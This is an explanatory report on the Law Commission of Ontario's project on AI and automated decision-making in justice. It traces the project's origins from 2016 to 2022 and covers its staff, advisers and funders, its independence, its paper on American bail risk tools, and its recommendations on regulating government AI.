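# The Law Commission of Ontario's project on AI and automated decision-making: origins, people and phases

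## What is the Law Commission of Ontario, and how did its AI project begin?

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent law reform agency in Toronto. It studies areas of law that may be outdated or unfair, consults the people they affect, and publishes recommendations for changing them. Since the late 2010s, one of its main subjects has been artificial intelligence (AI), especially what happens to people's legal rights when governments, police forces and courts use software to help make decisions about them. This work grew out of a wider inquiry into technology and law called the Digital Rights Project, and continues as of December 2026.

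### An adviser without powers

Ontario's attorney general announced a new law reform commission on 30 November 2006, according to a report at the time by YFile, York University's news service. The province had been without one since 1995. Funding began on 1 January 2007, and the founders launched the agency publicly on 7 September 2007. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) gives the September date in its strategic plan, and it is the best one to use. The year 2008, which sometimes appears instead, is when the agency published its first report, on the fees that businesses charged people for cashing government cheques. Nye Thomas, writing as executive director, marked ten years since that report's release in November 2008 in *Reflecting on the past and preparing for the future*, a 2018 message in the LCO's newsletter.

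The LCO is based on an agreement rather than a statute. The parties are the Law Foundation of Ontario (which makes grants to support access to justice), the province's Ministry of the Attorney General, the dean of Osgoode Hall Law School, the deans of Ontario's other law schools, and the law society that regulates the province's lawyers. The LCO is an unincorporated non-profit body with its offices at Osgoode, which is part of York University. Its job under the agreement is to recommend reforms, stimulate debate about law and promote legal research.

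None of these jobs gives the LCO power over anyone. A ministry can adopt an LCO recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and only the legislature can amend an Ontario statute. The link between advice and result is even less direct in criminal justice, because the federal Parliament makes the criminal law while the province runs much of the system that applies it. The LCO's *Accountable AI* (2022) describes the agency's reports as having led to amended legislation and changed policy, and as often cited by judges. This is the LCO's own account and covers all its work since 2007, from pensions to class actions, so it isn't evidence that any recommendation about AI became law.

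### Algorithms, AI and automated decisions

A benefit claim shows how the main terms differ. Suppose a ministry pays a housing benefit and receives more claims than its staff can check. It buys a program that scores every claim for the risk of fraud and passes those with high scores to an investigator. The steps the program follows to turn a claim into a score are an algorithm. A programmer might write a very simple one that adds ten points if the claimant changed address twice in a year. With machine learning, a branch of AI, the program would instead derive its own rules from thousands of old claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent.

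The term "AI" is looser. In 2019, Richard Zuroff of Element AI, a Canadian AI developer, gave lawyers a broad definition. The Law Commission of Ontario summarised it as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve some goal as well as it can.

The term automated decision-making (ADM) describes how a technology is used, whatever the technique. The ministry in the example is doing ADM whether a programmer wrote the scoring rules or the software learned them, and whether the program stops the payment itself or flags the claim for an official who then stops it. This breadth makes sense for a law reform agency, since a family can lose its rent money to a crude points system as easily as to a neural network. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Automated Decision-Making in the Criminal Justice System* (2019), a package of background material for a forum, cited a real case in Michigan,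 where an agency's review found a 70% error rate in fraud findings against people claiming unemployment benefits. But the breadth also makes a statute harder to draft. One question in the same package was how to define "algorithm" in a law that would require officials to disclose that they use one.

### From open data to digital rights, 2016 to 2018

Under its founding agreement, the LCO was to consider technology as a way of increasing access to justice, according to its own early account of its mandate. Access to justice means people's practical ability to use the law and get a fair hearing. The first event that led to the AI project still treated technology in this way. On 15 April 2016, the LCO held a forum on open data in the justice system with Legal Aid Ontario, which funds legal help for people on low incomes, and the Canadian Forum on Civil Justice. According to the LCO, 50 lawyers,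 academics and provincial officials came to discuss how to collect, release and use data, in response to an open government initiative by the premier, Kathleen Wynne. The forum was not about algorithms that judge people, but Thomas later counted a 2016 symposium on "Big Data", evidently this one, as the beginning of the LCO's "digital" work.

In 2017 the agency began to research technology and law reform more generally. It also opened a project on internet defamation, and late in the year its class actions project won federal money to build a public online catalogue of cases. Both projects examined how the internet had affected an established legal topic. The use of software to make or shape decisions became a prominent issue the next spring.

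On 14 May 2018 the LCO and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, held a full-day roundtable in Toronto for about two dozen people. (A list in *Accountable AI* mistakenly dates the event to March 2018. The roundtable report and a notice the LCO posted the week of the event both give the May date.) *Digital Rights, Digital Society Roundtable Report* (Ahmed and Fritsch, 2018) describes four phases of the organisers' work. First, the LCO's research in 2017 identified people and organisations to invite. Staff then interviewed most of the participants in advance, asking what worried them most and which parts of their subject were ripe for law reform. Next, the organisers looked for common themes in the interviews and were surprised to find several. The fourth phase was the roundtable itself, where participants explained why they had come, examined the themes together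 and split into small expert groups to work through the law and policy of each.

There were six themes. The first, algorithmic accountability, was about how the public can make sure that machine decisions, on anything from bail to the price of a plane seat, are transparent, fair and open to challenge. The platform marketplace covered privacy, online contracts and consumer rights. Digital civil society was about public participation in decisions on technology. Regulatory approaches to technology covered what tools governments have when technology changes faster than the law, and whether that lag is a priority. Digital justice and equity principles covered human rights and due process (the right to fair procedure, such as notice, a hearing and reasons). The last theme, technology and work, was mostly about people who earn their living through apps such as Uber.

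AI was therefore one item in a broad programme, and it also came up in several of the others. Ahmed and Fritsch reported a suggestion that engineers could build the protections of Ontario's Human Rights Code into an algorithm, and a worry that people applying for housing or immigration status might never learn that an algorithm had played a part. The organisers drew the six themes from interviews with guests they had chosen, who included executives of legal technology companies, privacy campaigners, law professors and the chief executive of the e-book company Kobo. The themes are therefore a fair record of what specialists in Toronto thought urgent in 2018, but may not show more than that. Ahmed and Fritsch called the insights preliminary and promised more concrete proposals after a later consultation.

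By late 2018, the LCO had consulted more than 50 technologists, academics, lawyers, advocates and business leaders. According to the LCO newsletter article *LCO is leading the way for a new digital rights agenda in Ontario*, Ryan Fritsch, the LCO lawyer in charge, planned to divide "digital rights" into three areas: the accountability of algorithms and AI, consumer protection, and employment law for people working in the digital economy. He said that many people were studying these issues nationally and internationally, but hardly anyone was asking how a province should regulate them. He also thought the LCO's usual way of working was too slow for the subject, and he expected to launch the first project early in 2019.

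In the same newsletter, Thomas distinguished the new project from what most lawyers understood by digital access to justice, such as electronic filing, online forms and legal information on the web. The LCO would look at "digital due process", automated legal decisions, click-through contracts and gig work. Its mandate had originally included technology as a possible remedy for an inaccessible legal system, but the LCO now also saw it as a possible cause of new injustice. On 20 November the LCO held another roundtable to gather ideas and frameworks for the project. One participant, the legal scholar Lorne Sossin, wrote a blog post whose title suggests that algorithms had become a central concern. The LCO gave the title as *The Algorithm of Justice? Fairness and Digital Rights*.

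### Criminal and civil justice, 2019

Work on the first of Fritsch's three areas began on schedule. In February 2019 the Law Foundation of Ontario (2019) announced a grant for research on automated decisions across the justice sector, and on 22 March the LCO held a one-day forum on ADM in criminal justice. The LCO's partners were the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto institute that studies technology and human rights; the university's International Human Rights Program; and the Criminal Lawyers' Association. The LCO called the event Canada's first multidisciplinary forum on the subject.

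The morning began with a lesson for lawyers on code and data. American researchers and advocates then described their country's experience, and speakers from the Toronto Police Service and the attorney general's ministry joined the Citizen Lab and the human rights program to discuss current and possible uses in Canada. One afternoon workshop dealt with predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. For the other, "Litigating Algorithms", the organisers mapped a criminal case from first police contact to parole and listed awkward questions for each stage. These included how a lawyer cross-examines an algorithmic decision, whether the defence can get a warrant for a company's secret source code, and who pays for the challenge.

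The organisers said they started with criminal law because criminal courts deal with fundamental rights every day and hold the state to a high standard of due process and transparency. They expected an analysis that could stand up there to give a solid base for reform in criminal, administrative or other law. They therefore treated criminal justice partly as a test bed, and they were also interested in other areas. Of the eleven uses for ADM they listed, five (child welfare, government benefits, housing, education and immigration) lie wholly or mainly outside criminal law.

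The organisers also wrote that Canada had no legal framework to guide the use of these technologies, although their reading list included the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which they dated to February 2019. The Directive sets rules for federal institutions' own systems. Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021) noted in *Regulating AI* that it effectively came into force only on 1 April 2020 and that no province had an equivalent. The organisers' statement was therefore close to right for Canada in March 2019 and entirely right for Ontario.

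Many lawyers still needed the basics, so on 15 May the LCO, Element AI and Osgoode held a free half-day primer, in person and by webcast. Thomas (2019) advertised it in *Algorithms and Justice* as "AI 101 for Lawyers" and also raised three problems. On disclosure, he asked whether people should be told only that an automated system exists, or should also see the data, the design policies and the source code. On discrimination, he asked how to stop such systems from repeating or worsening biased decisions. The third problem was how to preserve notice, a hearing, reasons and appeals when software makes part of the decision.

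At the primer, Jill Presser, a criminal lawyer, named four obstacles to challenging an algorithm in court: getting evidence when a company claims trade secrecy, dealing with an "expert" that is software, lawyers' and judges' poor grasp of the technology, and money. Patrick McEvenue of the federal immigration department described a system already in use. It picked out straightforward applications for temporary residence that met the eligibility criteria, and human officers made the final decision.

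*AI and Automated Decision-Making* (Fritsch and Thomas, June 2019) discusses the consequences of these technologies for access to justice and legal aid. Fritsch and Thomas spoke on the same subject to the International Legal Aid Group in Ottawa on June 18.

By the autumn, civil justice was as prominent in the project as criminal justice. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Access to Justice Week Data and Design Symposium* (2019), slides for a talk Thomas gave on 30 October, lists the parts of the Digital Rights Project, starting with AI in criminal justice and AI in administrative and civil justice. (Administrative justice covers decisions by ministries, agencies and tribunals, such as those on benefits or housing, and the means of challenging them.) The list also includes consumer protection, but not gig work, the third of Fritsch's areas.

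The civil and administrative forum followed on 10 December. The Law Commission of Ontario (2019) invited more than 30 people to the event, which it said would build on the criminal justice forum. The forum opened with three cases in which governments had used software to make or assist decisions: Medicaid benefits in Arkansas, teacher evaluation in Houston, and investigations of possible benefit fraud in the Netherlands. Administrative law and human rights experts then discussed disclosure, notice and bias, and officials and researchers discussed attempts at regulation, mainly the federal Directive and a New York City task force.

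In *Automated Decision-Making and the Civil and Administrative Justice System*, Susie Lindsay, writing as LCO counsel, recorded widespread concern about these systems, but also the suggestion that a tool that reproduces bias in old data might help to track and expose that bias. For law reform, she singled out comments that guidelines on "ethical AI" would not be enough and that new legislation was necessary, most urgently on liability, government procurement and disclosure. She also singled out the comment that new rules should address what governments do rather than the technology they use to do it. These comments came from an invited audience and were not yet LCO recommendations, but the view that guidelines cannot replace legislation became a central conclusion of *Regulating AI* sixteen months later.

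By the end of 2019, the LCO had both criminal justice and civil and administrative justice on its AI agenda and had held a forum on each. It published its first major AI paper, on criminal justice, in October 2020, and its main work on civil and administrative justice came afterwards. The sequence reflects the order of publication more than a change of direction.

### Which year was the start?

The project can be dated to 2018, 2019 or 2020, depending on what counts as its start. In 2018 the LCO set up the Digital Rights Project and, with Mozilla, identified algorithmic accountability as a priority. The LCO itself treats the 2018 work as part of the AI project. Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay counted the Mozilla roundtable among the project's completed initiatives, and the LCO still includes the roundtable report on a project page that covers work up to 2025. The project's first grant and its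 first events wholly about automated decisions came in 2019. Its first major paper followed in 2020, and at about that time the LCO renamed the work "AI, ADM and the Justice System".

Early 2019 is the most defensible single start date for the project. The May 2018 roundtable covered online contracts and gig work as much as algorithms. October 2020 is too late, because by then the project had already held two forums, run a course for lawyers and produced a paper on legal aid.

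## Who has run, advised and paid for the project?

The LCO's executive director, Nye Thomas, and two of its lawyers, Ryan Fritsch and Susie Lindsay, have led its work on AI. They have relied heavily on students, outside authors and advisers. Many of the outsiders work for the ministries, courts and police forces that the LCO's reports cover, and several of the LCO's funders have seats on its board. The LCO still calls itself independent, and whether that is fair depends on who these people are and what they control.

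### A small staff

Thomas has run the LCO since October 2015, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025). He came from Legal Aid Ontario, where he was director general of policy. He had also been policy director of the Ipperwash Inquiry, which examined the 1995 police killing of the Indigenous protester Dudley George. He co-wrote the LCO's 2019 paper on AI and legal aid and its 2021 paper *Regulating AI*, and he co-edited its 2025 papers on criminal justice. He has also spoken publicly for the project, presenting it in October 2019 at a symposium for 260 people hosted by two of the LCO's funders, the Law Foundation and the Law Society of Ontario.

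Fritsch joined in December 2016, also from Legal Aid Ontario, where he had led the mental health strategy. He had also sat on a mental health subcommittee of the Toronto Police Services Board and co-chaired a coalition on police record checks. He was the project's first lead, in 2018, and later took charge of its criminal justice work.

Lindsay joined the LCO in November 2018 after twelve years as a litigator. She had been regulatory counsel at the telephone company Bell Canada, then defended civil claims and handled administrative law cases at a small firm. She had also been a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. She wrote up the LCO's December 2019 forum on civil and administrative justice, and she now leads its work on AI regulation and human rights.

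None of the three has worked only on AI. Fritsch also worked on the law of the last stages of life and on consumer protection, and Lindsay on class actions. *Accountable AI* (2022) makes 19 recommendations on how governments should answer for their use of AI. The Law Commission of Ontario credited Lindsay as its principal author and also named two other lawyers (Thomas and Erin Chochla), two administrative staff, a graphic designer and five student scholars. Chochla, a research lawyer, had already co-written *Regulating AI* with Thomas and Lindsay.

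Thomas and Fritsch edited the five criminal justice papers of April 2025. They wrote the introduction together, and Fritsch wrote the paper on police use of AI. Seven outside authors wrote the other three, and seven students helped with research. Armando D'Andrea and Gideon Christian's *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025) deals with software that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. D'Andrea is a staff lawyer at Legal Aid Ontario, and Christian is a law professor at the University of Calgary.

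For the paper on trials and appeals, the LCO paired Paula Thompson, an official at the Ministry of the Attorney General, with Eric Neubauer, a defence lawyer who co-chaired the Criminal Lawyers' Association's technology committee. Brenda McPhail from the office of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Marcus Pratt of Legal Aid Ontario, and Jagtaran Singh of the Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote the paper on oversight. The five authors knew the system from the inside in a way that two LCO editors could hardly have matched, but several were writing about matters in which their employers had a stake.

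### The advisers

Twelve people advised the LCO on *Accountable AI*. Five worked in law schools: Abdi Aidid (Toronto), Jonathon Penney (Osgoode), Jennifer Raso (Alberta), Teresa Scassa (Ottawa) and Christiaan van Veen, who directed a project on human rights and the digital welfare state at New York University. Julia Stoyanovich, also at New York University, was the only computer scientist. Amy Bihari was a senior manager in the Ontario government, and Michelle Mann was general counsel at the federal Department of Justice. Pratt brought experience in legal aid, and Insiya Essajee was counsel to the Ontario Human Rights Commission. Carole Piovesan, co-founder of the firm INQ Data Law, and Raj Anand of WeirFoulds, who also chaired the LCO's board, were in private practice. The LCO says this panel helped in "earlier phases", so its work is probably over.

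The thirteen advisers on the criminal justice papers were a much more official group. Three came from the Ministry of the Attorney General and three from the Ministry of the Solicitor General, which is responsible for policing. Two worked in the office of the chief justice of Ontario's Superior Court, and one was the Toronto police's chief information security officer. The other four were Michael Swinburne of the Canadian Human Rights Commission and three academics: sociologist Daniel Konikoff, law professor Ben Perrin, and David Murakami Wood, from a criminology department.

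Nine of the thirteen committee members worked for institutions that might buy these systems, use them or rule on them. There are good reasons to consult such people, since they know how the courts and the police work in practice, and a reform they think unworkable is unlikely to get far. But the committee included no defence lawyer and nobody from a group representing accused people or heavily policed communities. The defence perspective came instead from the authors, mainly Neubauer and the two from Legal Aid Ontario.

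An adviser named in a report doesn't necessarily agree with it. In *Accountable AI*, the LCO warned that its findings and recommendations did not necessarily represent the views of its advisers, funders or supporters. In the 2025 disclaimer, the LCO added that the analysis and recommendations in the papers it published are not necessarily its own. An argument by D'Andrea and Christian is therefore theirs until the LCO adopts it in a final report. The disclaimers don't show how much an adviser influenced a text.

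### Partners

The LCO has also run events and written one major tool jointly with other organisations.

| Year | Partners | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mozilla Foundation | Roundtable on digital rights |
| 2019 | Citizen Lab, International Human Rights Program, Criminal Lawyers' Association | Forum on AI in criminal justice |
| 2019 | Element AI, Osgoode Hall Law School | AI primer for lawyers |
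| 2020 | Ontario Digital Service, a provincial government unit | Workshop on government AI |
| 2024 | Ontario Human Rights Commission | Human rights impact assessment for AI systems |

In the first two years, the partners came from universities, the technology world and the defence bar. From 2020 they were public bodies, which fits the project's turn towards regulating what governments do. The human rights work initially had another partner, since in 2022 the LCO listed it as a joint initiative with both the Ontario and Canadian human rights commissions.

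### The money

The LCO names Osgoode, the Law Foundation and the Law Society as funders. Osgoode and York University also give non-financial support. *Accountable AI* lists York as a fourth funder on one line and as a "supporter" on another, so the university's exact status in 2022 is unclear.

In February 2019, just before the first forum, the Law Foundation of Ontario gave the LCO a $100,000 grant, titled "Digital Rights and Access to Justice", to develop recommendations for a regulatory framework. The foundation publicised the grant again that November in its *Over $400K invested in research projects to examine technology's role* (2019), along with five other grants for law and technology research. One of those, also for $100,000, went to the International Human Rights Program for a study of predictive analytics in criminal justice, with the Citizen Lab as a partner. The foundation was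 therefore funding two of the organisers of the March 2019 forum to research related questions.

A further grant, from October 2019, supported the LCO's research on legal policy in general. It came from the Law Foundation of Ontario's Catalyst program, which provides core funding. It is easy to mistake for AI funding because the foundation's notice, *Law Commission of Ontario* (2019), names the Citizen Lab and the Criminal Lawyers' Association as partners. The amount was evidently the $550,000 for 2020 that appears in the foundation's *2019 Annual Report*.

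The AI project has depended more on the LCO's core funding than on the dedicated grant. A single payment of $100,000 could not have supported several lawyers for years, so the LCO must have paid for much of the work from its general budget. The foundation's annual reports don't divide the core grant by project, so the cost of the AI work can't be worked out from them.

The size of that core grant depends indirectly on interest rates. Lawyers and paralegals hold clients' money in trust accounts, and by law the interest on accounts that mix several clients' funds goes to the Law Foundation of Ontario. After expenses, the foundation passes 75% of this income to Legal Aid Ontario and makes grants from the rest. When rates fell in 2020, the foundation's projected revenue dropped by 45%, according to its *2020 Annual Report*, but it still gave the LCO $550,000 for 2021. High rates then brought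 record revenue, and the foundation's *2023 Annual Report* lists $668,500 for the LCO for 2024.

The foundation next approved $2,739,000 over three years from January 2025, according to Law Times' *Grants totaling $45.5 million announced by Law Foundation of Ontario*. That averages $913,000 a year, two-thirds more than in 2020 and 2021. The LCO also has other funders, so its whole budget is larger. Its plan for 2026 to 2028 includes a financial reserve and a search for new partners to support projects, according to Law Times' *Ontario Law Commission to concentrate on law reform, public education*.

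### How independent is the LCO?

According to the LCO, its board approves projects, discussion papers and reports, and consists of representatives of the founding partners and at-large members. The Ministry of the Attorney General, the Law Society and the Law Foundation each appoint a governor, and the dean of Osgoode sits for the law school. The ministry's appointee since May 2025 has been Olha Dobush, an assistant deputy attorney general, so a senior official of a ministry that the LCO advises helps approve that advice. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the LCO's job posting *Raj Anand LCO Access to Justice Research Fellowship* (2026), which describes the LCO as "independent of stakeholder interests".

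Some people advised on the project while sitting on the LCO's board, so its advisers and approvers overlapped. Jane Mallen, an assistant deputy attorney general, was on both the board and the advisory committee for the criminal justice papers. Anand advised on *Accountable AI* while chairing the board. The LCO disclosed these double roles, printing them beside each person's name.

Government influence is one possible source of bias, and contributors' employers are another. The paper on oversight of AI in criminal justice had authors from the privacy commissioner's office and the human rights commission, two bodies that might gain powers or money if the province wanted more oversight. Legal aid is even better represented. Thomas and Fritsch came from Legal Aid Ontario, Pratt advised on one report and co-wrote a later paper, and D'Andrea co-wrote another. Legal Aid Ontario has an obvious interest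 in the view that people need lawyers who can challenge an algorithm. That view may well be right, but many of the people developing it have worked in legal aid. No adviser on either list worked for a company that sells these systems.

Other facts suggest that the LCO can act independently. No single partner controls the board. The Ministry of the Attorney General is not among the current funders, and the main known grant lasts three years and covers the LCO's general work, so a funder can't easily punish one unwelcome report. The attorney general appoints two of the Law Foundation's five trustees, but the Law Society appoints the other three. The best evidence is *Accountable AI*, which urged the province to put its policy commitments on AI into legislation even though the LCO had an Ontario government manager on its panel and a ministry representative was entitled to a seat on its board.

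The LCO seems independent of any one government or funder. It is less independent of the legal system as a whole, whose main institutions founded it, fund it and help run it. That closeness is mostly an advantage for questions such as how a court should treat evidence from an algorithm. It is more of a problem when the question is whether police or courts should use a technology at all, because the people most exposed to the technology have had no seat of their own on the advisory committee.

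### A new chair and a research fellow, 2026

Andrew Pinto chaired the LCO's board from September 2018 until he left to become a judge in February 2020, according to WeirFoulds, the law firm of his successor, Raj Anand. Anand became chair in April 2020 and stepped down on 21 May 2026. Neha Chugh succeeded him the next day, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *The LCO Bids Farewell to Chair Raj Anand and Welcomes New Chair* (2026).

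Chugh has practised criminal defence law in eastern Ontario since 2011 and is also a prosecutor at the Akwesasne Mohawk Court. She brings her defence experience to the LCO's leadership as the project returns to criminal justice. She also has ties to two funders. She joined the board in January 2021 as the Law Foundation's representative, and she is a bencher, or governor, of the Law Society.

In April 2026, while Anand was still chair of the LCO, his family's foundation and Osgoode created a $1 million fund for access to justice (York University, *Osgoode Hall Law School launches $1M Access to Justice Fund*, 2026). Part of it pays for summer placements for law students, and part for a research fellowship at the LCO that bears Anand's name and is worth up to $100,000 a year. Fellows may propose their own subject, and Anand left the board three weeks before applications closed on 12 June. Both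 facts lessen any concern that a sitting chair who gives money to the body he leads might influence its choice of research.

The first fellow is Jake Effoduh, an assistant professor of law at Toronto Metropolitan University who works on AI. His one-year project is to draft an accountability framework for algorithms in Ontario's administrative justice system, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Announcing the Inaugural Raj Anand LCO Access to Justice Research Fellow* (2026). He is focusing on the Human Rights Tribunal, which hears discrimination claims; the Landlord and Tenant Board, which decides evictions and rent disputes; and the Social Benefits Tribunal, which hears appeals about social assistance. He plans to draw on the experiences of people who appear before these tribunals, especially those most at risk of harm from badly governed technology.

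## How did the project move from criminal justice to government regulation and civil justice, 2020 to 2022?

The LCO's October 2020 paper on criminal justice was a study of American bail courts. By June 2022 the agency was advising the Ontario government on software in welfare, child protection and other civil matters. The American experience convinced the LCO that people can't fix a flawed system by challenging it one case at a time, so it turned to regulation. It then concluded that regulation would do little for people who had no realistic way to bring a case.

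### Risk scores in American bail courts

The 2020 paper, *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*, is about pretrial risk assessment, in which a statistical tool helps a judge decide whether to release someone awaiting trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, created a leading example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases of past defendants and checked it against another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021).

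After an arrest, officials check records for nine facts, listed by the R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank: the person's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies or violence, any earlier sentence of imprisonment, and any missed court dates in the past two years or before then. Race is not on the list. A formula then turns the facts into separate scores for missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Each score uses its own selection of the nine facts, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

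Local policymakers draw up a chart, sometimes called a release matrix, that matches scores with recommendations such as release, release on conditions or detention. The judge sees the recommendation, which is usually not binding, and makes the bail decision.

The Law Commission of Ontario chose these tools as its case study because bail sets a person's liberty against public safety and demands high standards of fairness. It also thought they were probably the most widely used algorithmic decision tools in criminal courts anywhere, and their spread had drawn unusual scrutiny. In Law Times' *Technology’s development needs to include broad involvement by stakeholders, says report*, Thomas said Canada was exploring the technology but not yet using it.

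American reformers had promoted the tools as a way to reduce racial bias by police, prosecutors and judges. Within a few years, many critics were calling the tools themselves racist. The "fall" in the paper's title describes the tools' reputation better than their use. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the PSA, reported that the tool can increase releases without harming court attendance or public safety. The organization has an interest in the PSA, but its summary suggests a more mixed record than the title implies.

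### Ten lessons, and three of them in detail

The LCO drew ten lessons for Canada. Four concern historical bias in data, competing measures of fairness, data secrecy, and data accuracy. Another is that lawyers and judges can misread scores, or trust them too readily because a machine produced them. The other five are that policymakers should distinguish predictions from legal and policy choices, follow best practices, involve the public, make algorithms legally accountable, and not rely on litigation to fix the system.

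Historical bias starts with what the records measure. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a tool built on arrest data will rate them as more dangerous. Leaving race out of the formula doesn't solve this, because criminal records can act as a proxy for race. Some entries may also be poor evidence of crime. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) examines how the PSA responds to police charges that never lead to a conviction.

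The dispute over fairness became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. It found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Other researchers replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Research on the subject has grown greatly since 2016, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).

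Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a tool labels 60 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B "high risk", and police later rearrest 40 people in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, police rearrest 60% of those with the label (36 of 60, and 12 of 20) and 10% of those without it (4 of 40, and 8 of 80), so the label means the same thing in both groups. But among the people whom police never rearrest, the tool wrongly labelled 40% in group A (24 of 60) and only 10% in group B (8 of 80).

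As long as the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can pass both tests. *Reprogramming Fairness*, an article from Columbia University's human rights law review, reaches the same conclusion about sentencing algorithms. Someone has to choose which measure to use, and that choice is as much legal and moral as statistical. The LCO similarly described where to set the cut-off for a "high" score as a policy choice, according to extracts in Slaw's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform* (2021).

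The lesson about litigation did the most to shape the project's later work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin trial judge had relied partly on COMPAS when sentencing a man to six years in prison, and the state's supreme court refused to order disclosure of how the tool worked. Canadian courts might be more willing to order disclosure. Lisa Silver and Gideon Christian, in *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology* (2020), pointed to a 2005 Supreme Court of Canada ruling that gave a prisoner access to software information for a challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights.

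But even with the information, an accused person has to pay for the challenge. The court then rules on that person's case and can't easily rewrite data standards for a whole province. Slaw noted that people whom a tool favours have no reason to sue. The LCO concluded that Canada needed comprehensive law reform before adopting the tools.

### Should courts use the tools at all?

Silver and Christian, both law professors, called the paper one of the most comprehensive discussions of AI in criminal justice to date. Their main criticism was that it skipped the basic question of whether a machine should have any part in deciding who goes to jail, which they wanted debated first. The LCO recommended transparency, accountability and public participation in designing the tools, all of which help to control a technology that someone has already decided to use.

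For bail in particular, Silver and Christian also feared that a risk score would be mistaken for an individual assessment. The Supreme Court of Canada has told judges to treat each accused person as an individual, but a risk score describes how a group of people with similar records behaved.

The criticism is partly fair. The LCO did ask whether Canada should have a moratorium, and it concluded that adopting the tools then would be a mistake. Thomas also said publicly that their arrival wasn't inevitable. But the LCO put most of its effort into conditions for using them, and a government could one day say it had met those conditions. The objection about individual treatment would still apply to a transparent and carefully audited tool. However, judges who decide without a tool also generalise and can be biased, so rejecting risk scores doesn't solve the original problem.

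The disagreement didn't keep Christian away from the project: the LCO's 2025 paper on risk assessment is by D'Andrea and Christian.

### A longer list of papers

The LCO had planned its move into regulation and civil justice before anyone reviewed the bail paper. In October 2020 it announced a series of three papers, and by April 2021 it had added a fourth and changed two titles.

| Plan in October 2020 | Plan in April 2021 | Publication |
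|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* | Already published | October 2020 |
| *Regulating AI: An International Survey* | *Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices* | April 2021 |
| *AI, Algorithms and Government Decision-Making* | *AI, ADM and Government Decision-Making* | June 2022, evidently as *Accountable AI* |
| None | *Probabilistic Genotyping DNA Tools in Canadian Criminal Courts* | June 2021 |

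The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) had promised a paper called *AI, ADM and Government Decision-Making* for 2021, but no paper with that title seems to have appeared. *Accountable AI*, which the LCO describes as its third major AI report, covers the same subject and came out at least five months after the end of that year.

### Testing the issues on civil servants

In late 2020 the LCO ran four workshops with the Ontario Digital Service, the unit responsible for helping the provincial government develop AI. The workshops used an invented case about eligibility for social benefits to follow an AI system through design, implementation, evaluation and legal challenge. The LCO lists participants from ministries including transportation, finance and agriculture, along with federal officials, the City of London in Ontario and some of the LCO's advisers.

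The LCO published the results in March 2021 as *Legal Issues and Government AI Development*. The report offered eight insights, according to Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on AI and automated decision-making systems*. Governments need clear legal rules, but the rules must suit the context. They need many kinds of expertise throughout a system's life, public consultation, better disclosure, and a working culture that allows for repeated testing and revision. They should also check systems for bias and manage risks, including the risk of being sued.

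The workshops gave the LCO a view from inside government that the American material couldn't provide. Officials described tight deadlines, imperfect data, outdated regulations and unclear law. Thomas and colleagues took these difficulties seriously but thought governments could overcome them. They said the difficulties didn't excuse a government from its duties on human rights and fair procedure. The LCO's list of participants names no group representing benefit claimants, even though the example was about benefits and one of the insights was that the public needs to participate.

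### *Regulating AI* and the gap in the provinces

*Regulating AI* followed on 14 April 2021, according to Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap*, though the Law Commission of Ontario gives 26 April in its list of publications. The paper's main Canadian example was the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

Before a federal department puts a system into use, a senior official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a form with about 60 questions. Some cover the stakes, whether the effects are reversible and whether people can challenge a decision. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher levels bring stricter duties on notice, explanation, expert review, staff training and human involvement. Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, checking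 data quality and telling people how to contest a decision. The department must also publish the assessment.

Thomas and colleagues preferred this sliding scale to a 2020 European Commission proposal that would have added binding rules only for "high-risk" systems. They worried that a government might understate a system's risk to avoid regulation, which would let it escape the proposed European rules completely but not the Directive's basic duties.

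They also found serious weaknesses in the Directive. It is an internal government rule that gives individuals no right to sue when a department breaks it. It covers administrative decisions about a department's clients, so it apparently doesn't apply to predictive policing or bail tools, and it exempts national security. It doesn't expressly require systems to comply with the Charter or human rights law, and it allows the expert reviewers to be government employees.

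The biggest problem was the lack of a provincial equivalent, because police forces, child welfare agencies, school boards, hospitals and municipalities all fall outside the Directive and make some of the decisions that affect people most. Several Ontario police forces, including Toronto's and Ottawa's, had already used facial recognition. The province published a catalogue of its algorithms, but in March 2021 it described only eight tools, one of them a COVID-19 questionnaire for people entering courthouses. Thomas and colleagues called the catalogue a good start and wanted disclosure to be mandatory across the provincial government. In Canadian Lawyer's *The train is coming*, Thomas urged Canada to act quickly while it could still write rules in advance.

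### Binding law and softer guidance

The LCO proposed a "mixed model" in which legislation would set the basic duties for all government systems, more specific rules would govern particular ministries, tribunals or courts, and standards and best practices would cover technical detail. If a ministry used software to score benefit claims for fraud, for example, a statute might require the ministry to disclose the system and assess its risks. A ministry directive might then specify when an official must review a score, and a technical standard might set out how to test the data for bias.

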